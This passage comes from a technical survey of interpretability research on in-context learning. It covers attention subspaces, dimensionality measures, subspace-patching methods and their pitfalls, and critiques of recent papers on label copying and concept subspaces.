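| 17 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| 27 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.97 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same values for periods 2, 5 and 10, because adding ten completes a whole number of cycles. Only the longer period distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed that the four directions with periods up to 10 encode the unit digit and the other two encode the approximate size of k.

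To test this, they projected a head's vectors onto each subspace, then removed that subspace and kept the rest. With only the unit subspace of the strongest head, the model usually got the unit digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. Without that subspace, nearly all the wrong answers came from errors in the unit digit. Similar tests supported the magnitude subspace, though the results were somewhat weaker for the head in layer 13.

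Removing the period-2 direction, which should encode whether k is odd or even, caused few additional errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a guess between odd and even would be right half the time. Redundancy may be a better explanation, because two period-10 directions with different shifts already determine the unit digit of k, and therefore its parity.

The compact account works much less well in Qwen.

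| Model | Accuracy with five demonstrations | Accuracy with three heads and no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 29% |

Only one of Qwen's three heads had the periodic pattern. Hu and colleagues think this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama treats each number below 100 as one token. But even their best weighted combination of heads gave Qwen only 61%, so much of its mechanism remains unidentified.

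### From label positions to a rule

The three heads take most of their information from the label tokens, as label-copying heads do. To identify this information, Hu and colleagues used a prompt whose demonstrations followed different rules. At each label token, they projected the head's value-output vector onto its six-dimensional subspace and compared the result with the vector for each possible k. The best-matching k was the difference between that demonstration's output and its input. A label token "19" after the input 12 would therefore contribute the direction for 7.

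The content of each demonstration has therefore reached its label token, as the first of the four claims requires, but a difference rather than the label itself moves on to the query position. The heads also don't need to match the query with a similar demonstration, since every demonstration in an ordinary prompt gives the same k. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports a similar pattern in other simple tasks, where each demonstration contributes a task signal, the signals approximately add, and clearer demonstrations receive more weight.

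Hu and colleagues also propose that later demonstrations correct errors in earlier ones. Across 100 prompts for each k, they measured how strongly each of the five label tokens carried the right signal, then correlated the measurements. For the strongest head, the ten pairwise correlations added up to −1.74 on average, where the lowest possible total for five variables is −2.5. So one signal has a strong tendency to be weak when others are strong, but this doesn't show that later signals respond to errors. Corrupting an early signal and measuring the change in later ones would test whether they do.

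### Which tasks need copying

How a model answers depends on what it can learn only from the prompt. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", it has to get the word itself from the demonstrations, because nothing in training links "foo" to numbers. The simplest method is to copy the label from the best match, but a model could also form the rule that numbers are "foo" and apply it without comparing the query to individual demonstrations. With "positive" and "negative", the demonstrations may only need to show which labels are in use. For capitals, translations and sums, the model has to infer a relation and apply it to the query, since the answer usually isn't in the prompt.

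Some tasks require a model to infer which feature matters before it can match the query with a demonstration. For example, to sort words by their third letter, a model first has to infer that the third letter is the relevant one. Gao and Gao's models failed at this task.

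## How subspaces are found and how patching them can mislead

The subspaces in these experiments vary greatly in size. An induction subspace in Llama 3 70B has up to 128 dimensions, the matching subspace in Qwen has about 100, and Hu and colleagues kept six directions per head. These sizes are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things by different methods.

### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

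"Low-dimensional" can refer to the limit that a head's dimension places on the rank of its query-key matrix. In GPT-2 Small, this limit is 64 regardless of the input text.

The term can also mean that a set of vectors varies mostly along a few directions. Researchers test for this by collecting key vectors or attention outputs over many texts and measuring the variance along each direction.

The main question for label copying is how few directions a task needs. If a subspace is enough for a task, changing the activation inside it changes the answer as expected, while changes outside it have little effect.

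The directions with the most variance are not always the ones a task needs. In the earlier two-coordinate example, sentiment was 1 or −1 and topic was 3 or −3. If all four combinations are equally common, sentiment has variance 1 and topic has variance 9, so topic accounts for 90% of the total. A researcher who kept only enough directions to account for 90% of the variance would keep topic and discard sentiment, the only coordinate the task needs.

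### Counting dimensions

Principal component analysis gives each direction an eigenvalue λ, which is the variance along that direction. The simplest count uses a variance threshold. It is the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen percentage v of the variance:

$$d_v=\min\left\{d:\ \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D}\ \ge\ \frac{v}{100}\right\}$$

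The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

It equals D when all D directions have the same variance, and 1 when a single direction has all of it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use a third measure, the effective rank. It starts from the singular values σ of the centred data, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues:

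$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Taking square roots gives the weaker directions more influence on the result. These measures can differ considerably even with only four directions, for example when the eigenvalues are 10, 10, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Calculation | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of variance | 20/22 = 91% with two directions | 2 |
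| 98% of variance | 21/22 = 95% with three directions | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 22²/202 | 2.4 |
| Effective rank | from the square roots 3.16, 3.16, 1 and 1 | 3.5 |

A researcher could describe the same activations as two-dimensional or four-dimensional, depending on the measure of dimensionality and any threshold it uses. To compare the dimensions reported in two studies, both must use the same measure and threshold.

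### Keys and attention outputs on ordinary text

In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how many dimensions key vectors occupy in eleven language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. They ran principal component analysis separately on each head's keys, using three collections of English text. In models with 128-dimensional heads, about 80 directions accounted for 90% of the variance on average. The counts for each layer were similar across the three collections. In most models, the counts were higher for keys measured after rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text.

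They used this structure to speed up attention by ranking earlier tokens with approximate scores from the top 25 to 50% of key directions, then computing exact scores only for the best-ranked tokens. In the setting they highlight, this made attention up to 45% faster and reduced accuracy by an average of 6.8%. The leading directions are evidently enough to find most of the tokens that matter.

Eighty out of 128 is still many directions, and variance in the keys doesn't determine the scores by itself. If the keys vary widely along a direction in which the query vector is always zero, that variation doesn't affect the scores. Singhania and colleagues acknowledge that other directions might approximate the scores better than principal components do.

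Wang, Ge and colleagues measured what whole attention layers add to the residual stream. An attention layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads of dimension 128, which together could fill all 4,096 dimensions of the stream, so the limit on each head's size doesn't force the combined output to be low-dimensional. But the effective rank of that output was only about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They found similar gaps in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. The conference version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank to overlap among the subspaces that different heads write to.

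An earlier version, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025), stated the result as a variance threshold, with about 60% of directions accounting for 99% of the variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is almost 2,500 directions. The attention output is low-dimensional compared with the rest of the network, but not in the sense that label copying requires.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needed to predict ordinary text. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the attention output's directions were enough to recover over 99% of the performance lost when they removed the output. MLP outputs needed 95% of their directions. This test reflects how the model uses the directions as well as their variance, but it averages over all kinds of text, so a direction that matters only for prompts with labelled examples would hardly affect the result.

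### Finding channels in the weights

Researchers can also look for subspaces in a model's weights without running it on any text. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for how strongly one head's output feeds into another head. If $W_1$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and $W_2$ the matrix through which the later head reads, the score is

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F}$$

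where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In large models, this score is very noisy. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, made it more useful by first splitting each head's matrix with the singular value decomposition:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term reads one direction, $v_i$, and writes to one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Scoring the terms separately can reveal a channel that scoring the whole matrix misses. For example, suppose an earlier head writes to one direction with strength 10 and to a second with strength 1, while the later head reads only the second. The score for the whole matrix is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. The first term alone scores 0, and the second scores 1.

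Merullo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads then reduce attention to it, and mover heads copy the other name. For one inhibition head, a single term of the 64 scored five standard deviations above the average with the mover head. Deleting the best-scoring term of an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%.

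They also set an inhibition head's output to different points along the line that one term writes to. This was enough to shift the mover head's attention from one name to the other. The line encoded whether the name to avoid came first or second, but not the name itself. Random heads and other terms didn't have this effect.

Merullo and colleagues found such channels into a later head's queries and values, but not into its keys. They tested keys on the link from a previous-token head to an induction head. Label copying depends on the same type of link, because the content of a demonstration has to affect the key at its label token. Singular vectors may therefore be a poor way to find the subspace in which heads match demonstrations. They also show only which channels are available, because the weights they come from are the same for every prompt.

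### Contrasting keys that match with keys that don't

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the directions in which one head compares a particular feature. Their method has four steps:

1. For each query vector q, take a key $k^+$ that matches it in the chosen feature and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else the same.
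2. Average the matrices $q\,k^{+\top}$ and $q\,k^{-\top}$ over many examples and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Apply the singular value decomposition to the difference, ΔC. The left singular vectors are directions in query space and the right ones are directions in key space.
4. Keep enough singular values to account for 99% of the sum of their squares.

In the two-coordinate example, take the coordinates themselves as queries and keys. If $k^+$ has the query's sentiment, $k^-$ has the opposite sentiment, and both have the same randomly chosen topic, then

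$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The method finds one direction, sentiment, even though topic has nine times the variance. This result depends on careful matching. If keys with the right sentiment also had the right topic, and keys with the wrong sentiment had the wrong topic, ΔC would have 2 and 18 on its diagonal, and topic would appear to be the main direction.

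A large singular value of ΔC shows that queries and keys vary together, but not that the head's score depends on this. The average score difference between matching and non-matching keys is the sum of ΔC's diagonal entries, which equals $\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^\top v_i$. A feature whose query and key directions are perpendicular adds nothing to this sum. Lee and colleagues therefore swapped two keys' components within the subspace and measured how much attention moved.

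They first tried the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew how many dimensions each of two features had. The method recovered these numbers when the head had enough room for both features. When the head had too little room, it represented the features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and the method gave the wrong numbers.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method found one direction for each of five categories, such as fruits, in heads that attend to the list items belonging to a named category. Finding a single direction per category is limited evidence because, if the query vectors for "fruits" vary only in ways unrelated to the items, ΔC is close to the average query multiplied by the difference between two average keys, and a matrix of this form always has rank one. The intervention is better evidence. Exchanging the components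 in the five-dimensional subspace moved attention to an item of the wrong category much more than exchanging those in a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention did not move, so the heads also used other information.

Lee and colleagues' other task is closer to label copying. The prompt places nine objects in lettered boxes, for instance jam in box Z, then asks which box holds the jam. The box letter is an arbitrary label, and a head has to find it through the object the prompt associates with it. They separated matching by the object's identity from matching by its position in the list. Matching by identity used nine or ten dimensions, while matching by position used two or three, fewer than the eight that nine positions could have needed.

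Exchanging either component between two box letters moved some of the attention, exchanging both moved most of it, and random subspaces of the same size had negligible effects. The order subspace also worked for objects that the researchers hadn't used to find it. These results show that a head can match a query with a label token in about a dozen dimensions. But the query names an object already in the prompt, so the task doesn't require the head to recognise that two different texts belong to the same class.

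Because a score is linear in the query vector, Lee and colleagues could also divide each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. If the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever subspace they remove first. They also have to choose the features in advance.

### Feature pairs and unsupervised partitions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention in terms of many learned features instead of a few chosen ones. Such features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions in a large dictionary. Suppose the query position is $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and position j is $\sum_m b_m g_m$, where f and g are feature directions. The attention score then divides into one term for each pair of features:

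$$z_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K z_j=\sum_i\sum_m a_i b_m\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_m$$

In the two-coordinate example, the query's score of −8 with demonstration A is the sum of +1 from sentiment and −9 from topic. The total alone doesn't show that the sentiments match. Kamath and colleagues add this kind of breakdown to attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output.

The quality of the dictionary limits the explanation. Any part of an activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild is missing from the sum, and a subspace with several dimensions may be spread over many features. Low-dimensional activations can also make the dictionary harder to train. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that 87% of the features in a million-feature dictionary for attention outputs never became active. Initializing the features within the directions where the outputs vary most reduced this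 to below 1%.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into subspaces without choosing features in advance. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, looks for a division in which activations lie close to their nearest neighbours within each subspace. Suppose two independent variables each have ten equally common values. About a tenth of all activations share any given value of one variable and so lie close together in a subspace that contains only that variable, while only about a hundredth share any given pair of values and lie close together in a subspace that mixes both. Short distances are therefore a sign that the division has separated the variables.

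Most of the resulting subspaces were interpretable, but Huang and Hahn say the division is still too coarse. The method uses only the distribution of activations, so finding a subspace this way doesn't show that any attention head reads it.

### Training a subspace to change the answer

Distributed alignment search uses the model's output to find a subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first proposes an algorithm with a variable, such as the class of the query, and then searches for where the model stores that variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

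The method runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt that differ in the variable. It rotates both activations with a matrix Q and replaces k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, then rotates the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+Q^\top D_k\,Q\,(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with k ones that select the coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the patched model gives the answer that the proposed algorithm would give. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of patched runs that give this answer. Researchers should measure it on prompts outside the training set. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a later version of the method that learns k during training. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) chooses k by repeating the search for different sizes.

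In classification, the choice of source prompts determines what a high patching score means. Suppose the base prompt labels praise "foo" and complaints "bar", and its query is praise. If the source prompt uses the same labels and its query is a complaint, the patch should change the answer to "bar" whether the subspace carries the class or the copied label. Swapping the labels in the source prompt distinguishes the two cases. The source prompt's answer is then "foo", so the patched answer stays "foo" if the subspace carries the copied label, but changes to "bar" if it carries the class.

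Even a perfect score doesn't show that a variable is the basic unit of a representation. In one of their two experiments, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment for whether one word entails another, but they could then divide this representation into parts for the identities of the two words.

### How a patch can use a direction that the model doesn't

The search accepts any subspace that produces the right answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the search can find a subspace the model doesn't use.

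Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first carries the feature, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second affects the output, but it has the same value on every prompt. Suppose the source and base activations differ by (2, 0), and the output equals the second coordinate. The unit vector along the diagonal is $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and patching along it adds

$$\big((2,0)\cdot v\big)\,v=\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$$

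The patch transfers part of the variation from the first coordinate to the second, where it affects the output.

| Patched part | Added to the activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |

Only the diagonal appears to carry the feature, although the model never computes anything with it. Training would also tend to find this direction, because patching at an angle θ from the first coordinate changes the output by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta=\sin2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that follows the variation in the activations, such as principal component analysis, would choose the first coordinate, and patching that coordinate would correctly show no effect.

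This problem can easily arise in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix then reduces them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues tested such a layer on the same kind of sentence that Merullo and colleagues used. They trained two directions to carry the order of the two names, one in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and one in the residual stream after it. They measured how much patching reduced the correct name's logit lead over the other name. A reduction of 100% removes the lead on average, and a larger one reverses it.

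| Patched part | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its inactive part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The inactive part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and the inactive part of the residual-stream direction is the part that the query matrices of three mover heads map to zero. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on its inactive part, and replacing the whole layer slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the mover heads' attention between the names (cosine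 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). But patching it switches more answers than replacing the entire residual stream does, so even this patch somewhat exaggerates the natural difference between the prompts.

The researchers tested every learned direction on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so memorised prompts don't explain the MLP result. Larger subspaces had the same problem, and it was slightly worse with 100 dimensions. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction in the hidden activations, and its effect was stronger than the original's. A successful search can therefore reflect the method's flexibility more than what the model has learnt.

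### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have an inactive part. A smaller effect after removing that part would then be a poor reason to reject the direction.

They support this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input x, the network's hidden activation is (x, 0, x). Its output, twice the second coordinate plus the third, equals x. The signal passes through the third coordinate, so patching that coordinate from input 5 into input 1 changes the output to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has an inactive part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would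 reject the right direction.

This calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap, but here the gap closes. The rescaled test also fails to catch the illusory diagonal between the first two coordinates, because only one direction in this network affects the output and every remainder lies along it. The toy network therefore doesn't show whether the test can distinguish good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues note that this distinction is artificial in the network, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

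Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the size of the MLP effect. A patch that switches 4.2% of the answers would normally count as a failed search. The lead can shrink by a large fraction without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the lead drops by about half. In their original paper, Makelov and colleagues argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half the lead. But this argument applies to components the model uses, and replacing the whole MLP activation didn't reduce the lead at all.

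The reply also criticises an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may just return the answer from the source prompt. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used separate test sentences.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. A strict accuracy threshold would therefore have accepted the residual stream direction, which passed the other checks, and rejected the MLP direction, which failed them. They also got 0% accuracy from each head alone in the layer where the information appears. A search confined to one head can therefore miss information spread over many, as seems to be the case with the readers in Qwen.

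The two groups disagree partly about what a patch should establish. A direction that changes the answer is useful for controlling the model whether or not the model normally uses it. The label-copying hypothesis, however, is about how the model computes the answer on an ordinary prompt, so the warning from Makelov and colleagues applies even if "illusion" is the wrong word.

### Controls for subspace patching

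The most common control is to patch a random subspace of the same size. But five random dimensions out of 128 contain on average only 4% of the squared difference between two activations, and almost any subspace chosen from the data will contain more. A stricter control is to patch the same number of highest-variance directions, or to repeat the whole search on a layer with random weights. If the search succeeds equally well on the random layer, its success on the real layer is not evidence that the model uses the subspace.

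Patching the complement means replacing everything outside the subspace and leaving the inside alone. If the subspace contains all the relevant information, this should leave the answer unchanged. In the illusory diagonal example, the complement is the other diagonal, and patching it adds (1, −1), which changes the output by −1. This control exposes the problem because the two diagonals have opposite effects that cancel when the whole activation changes. The result is harder to interpret in a large model, where the same information may exist in more than one place. Patching the complement may then change the answer even though the model also uses the subspace.

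Testing a subspace on prompts that weren't used to find it protects against overfitting, especially if those prompts have new texts and a new format. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search overfitted when the training data contained only a few names. However, patching the misleading MLP direction also had an effect on new sentences, so this test must be used with the other controls.

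Patching a subspace on other tasks can show what kind of information it carries. If patching a supposed sentiment subspace also changes the answers when the task is to classify topic, the subspace may carry the copied label, or a signal about which words are labels. It could still be important, but it would not be specific to sentiment. The comparison works best when both tasks use the same texts and labels.

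Patching the residual stream is safer than patching a single MLP layer, because everything a model computes at one position passes through the residual stream there. A patch that tests matching must also be applied before any label has reached the query position. The same precautions apply to subspaces found in other ways, such as by cross-covariance or by training one projection across many tasks.

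## Patching a small subspace: factual relations and inferred concepts

Two studies from 2026 patched subspaces in tasks where a model can't copy the answer from its demonstrations. In one, the model must infer the relation the demonstrations share, such as country to capital, and apply it to the query. In the other, it must find the word that fits a description. In both, replacing part of the residual stream at the query position restored most of the performance the model lost on a corrupted prompt.

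Both studies describe the subspace as holding a "concept", which is the relation in the first study and the object described in the second. By the last layers, however, the query position also holds the answer the model is about to give, so a patch that moves only the answer can look the same as one that moves a concept.

### Tasks that vary along a few directions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from linear regression. An input x has d coordinates, and its output is $w^\top x$, where w identifies the task. In their model, w always lies in the same r-dimensional subspace:

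$$w=U\beta,\qquad y=w^\top x=\beta^\top z,\qquad z=U^\top x$$

The columns of U are r perpendicular unit vectors, β specifies the task, and z contains the input's concept coordinates. The other d − r coordinates, t, do not affect the output.

As a stand-in for the transformer, Tang and colleagues use ridge regression, which fits a weight for every coordinate to M demonstrations and penalises large weights. It doesn't know U. They prove that its prediction always splits into two parts:

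$$\hat y=z^\top\hat\beta+\Delta(x)$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the estimate that ridge regression would make from the concept coordinates alone. The second part is leakage. In a small sample, irrelevant coordinates correlate with relevant ones by chance, so the regression gives the irrelevant ones some weight.

Suppose the first of two coordinates has weight 2 and the second is irrelevant. Given one demonstration with input (1, 1) and output 2, ridge regression with a tiny penalty fits the weights (1, 1). For the query (1, 0), it therefore predicts 1 instead of 2. The concept regression contributes 2 to this prediction, and the leakage contributes −1. Adding a second demonstration with input (1, −1) and output 2 removes the correlation between the coordinates, so the fitted weights become (2, 0) and the leakage disappears.

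The theorem bounds both parts. It assumes normally distributed inputs, outputs without noise, a penalty that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and little or no correlation between relevant and irrelevant coordinates in the population. M must also exceed a constant multiple of $L=r+\log(a/\delta)$, where a is a constant and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If the correlation is zero, then for some constants $K_1$ and $K_2$,

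$$\lVert\hat\beta-\beta\rVert\le K_1\frac{\sqrt L}{M},\qquad |\Delta(x)|\le K_2\Big(\lVert t\rVert+\frac{R}{\sqrt M}\lVert z\rVert\Big)R\sqrt{\frac LM}$$

The error in $\hat\beta$ depends on r, not on d, and shrinks as $1/M$. The leakage shrinks only as $1/\sqrt M$ and depends on d through R, which grows with the total variance of the irrelevant coordinates. If each has variance one, R is roughly $\sqrt{d-r}$.

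The split also holds for any single linear task, because U can always be the one direction in which w points, so it doesn't show that the regression has learned a structure shared by many tasks. A predictor that had learned such a structure, like the attention layer analysed by Kwon and colleagues, would not use the irrelevant coordinates and would have no leakage. Tang and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to look for a small task subspace in a language model, not as a proof that one exists.

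### Seventy-three directions in layer 30

To look for such a subspace, they gave Llama 3 8B prompts with 12 demonstrations of one relation. The 34 relations came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and each had 90 queries. First they patched the whole vector at the query position from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, layer by layer. This had almost no effect up to layer 14, a visible effect around layers 15 to 20, and an effect that rose steeply after layer 21. They chose layer 30, after which at most two of the model's 32 layers remain.

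They then found the subspace in three steps:

1. Collect the layer-30 vectors at the query position for n clean prompts in a matrix H, and a target vector for each prompt in a matrix Y.
2. Compute the cross-covariance $C=\tfrac1n H^\top Y$, which is large along directions where the activations vary together with the targets.
3. Apply the singular value decomposition to C and keep the fewest directions on the activation side that account for 98% of the sum of squared singular values.

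This gave 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, and on a translation task in Llama 3 8B. In the translation task, demonstrations such as "water → eau" show that the output should be French, and the competing prompt has Spanish demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy after each patch.

| Patched part | Llama 3 8B, relations | Qwen2.5 7B, relations | Llama 3 8B, French |
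|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Learned subspace | 60.5% (73 dimensions) | 53.0% (45) | 29.6% (92) |
| Everything else | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Whole vector | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Clean prompt, no patch | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |

On the factual relations, patching the learned subspace recovered 79% of the lost accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen. In translation it recovered only 41%, so more than half of the lost accuracy depended on information outside the subspace.

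Tang and colleagues also swapped relations for entities that belong to two, such as a country with a capital and an official language, by patching the state from one relation into a prompt for the other. Patching the learned subspace switched the answer to the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace fitted to an unrelated task. Without any patch, 2.5% of answers matched the new relation.

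### An uncertain baseline

Tang and colleagues describe the 40.0% baseline in two ways. They first say that the corrupted prompts contain demonstrations that no longer follow one relation, for example because their labels are shuffled. When they report the result, they call the baseline "zero-shot", which means a prompt without demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt gives the model no example of the format, whereas demonstrations with shuffled labels still show the format and perhaps the set of possible answers, which Min and colleagues found to be much of what demonstrations provide. Since the model already gave the right answer 40% of the time, it must often have had information about the relation before the patch.

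In an appendix experiment, Tang and colleagues computed how adding demonstrations to a bare query changed the layer-30 vector. They then added to the bare query's vector either the part of that change inside the learned subspace or the part outside it. As the number of demonstrations rose from one to twelve, accuracy rose from 51% to about 66% with the part inside the subspace and from 39% to 58% with the part outside it. The full prompt reached 75%.

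If the main baseline really was a bare query, the two experiments make the same intervention at twelve demonstrations. But patching everything outside the subspace had no effect in one and brought accuracy to 58% in the other. If the main baseline used shuffled labels, both results could be right, but the first wouldn't show that the rest of the vector is uninformative in general. Tang and colleagues accept that the rest carries some information and claim only that the learned subspace carries most of what they could recover.

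### The relation or the answer

The main text describes Y only as a matrix of targets. According to the appendix, each target is the vector in the model's final matrix for the first token of the correct answer. The target is the vector for "Paris" when the query is "France" and the vector for "Tokyo" when the query is "Japan", even though both queries use the same relation. The method therefore searches for directions that vary with the answer.

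A model could produce all the main results without representing the relation. If its layer-30 vector contained only the answer's output vector and unrelated noise, the cross-covariance would find the directions of the answer words. Patching those directions would restore the answer, while patching the rest of the vector would have no effect. A random subspace would mostly miss the answer directions, as would a subspace fitted to a task with different answers.

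The swap test doesn't distinguish between the possibilities either, because the two prompts concern the same entity. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of France. The table shows what it should output after a patch from a prompt about the official language of either France or Japan.

| What the subspace carries | Source: France's language | Source: Japan's language |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | French | French |
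| The answer | French | Japanese |
| Neither | Paris | Paris |

Distinguishing the first two rows requires a source prompt with a different entity from the target's. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses such a design for translation. The source prompt asks for an Italian word and the target prompt for a Chinese word with a different meaning, and the researchers measure the probability of each meaning in each language. The model should give the target's meaning in Italian if a patch moves only the language, and the source's meaning in Italian if it moves the finished answer.

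For comparison with their swaps, Tang and colleagues also replaced the whole vector. This switched the answer in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other. These rates are about the same as the model's ordinary accuracy on the new relations (75% and 64%), as one would expect if the patch carried over the answer the model was about to give in the source prompt.

The size of the subspace also suggests that it holds more than the relation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) defines a task vector as the average hidden state for one task minus the average over all tasks, for long prompts. These vectors sum to zero, so those for 34 relations span at most 33 directions, fewer than half of the 73 in Llama's subspace. The translation task has only two rules, French and Spanish, and one direction is enough to separate their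 averages, but the procedure selected 92. That task has many different answer words, which would explain why a subspace fitted to answers needs so many directions.

In another analysis, Tang and colleagues replaced relevant demonstrations with irrelevant ones and measured how far the inferred "task direction" moved from an ideal one, which they defined as the part of the correct answer's output vector that lies in the learned subspace. Alignment with this ideal fell as accuracy fell (correlation 0.79). But under this definition, prompts asking for the capitals of France and Japan have different ideal directions, although they call for the same task.

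Their best evidence for a relation-level representation comes from varying the format. For five relations, each in three prompt formats, they measured how tightly the changes caused by demonstrations clustered, using a silhouette score that runs from −1 to 1. In the learned subspace, the score was 0.41 when they grouped the changes by relation and −0.01 by format. In the rest of the vector, the scores were 0.02 and 0.17. The subspace therefore contains information about the relation that doesn't depend on the format. But the answers to any one relation are all of the same kind, such as cities or languages, and their output vectors may be similar enough to produce the same clusters.

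### From task to answer across the layers

If the subspace encoded the relation, a subspace fitted in the middle layers should also work, provided the relation is already present there. Tang and colleagues repeated the swaps in every layer, fitting a new subspace to each. In the middle layers, replacing the whole vector began to change the relation at an earlier layer than replacing the subspace did, and the two swaps had similar effects only in later layers. The team infers that the model first gathers information about the relation and then compresses it into a few directions. A simpler explanation is that a subspace fitted to answers works only once the answer is present.

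Findings about task vectors, which identify a task but not the answer to a particular query, give this explanation some support. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), task vectors usually restored the most accuracy in the middle layers. Yan and colleagues also report that task representations in 12 pretrained models are concentrated at middle depth.

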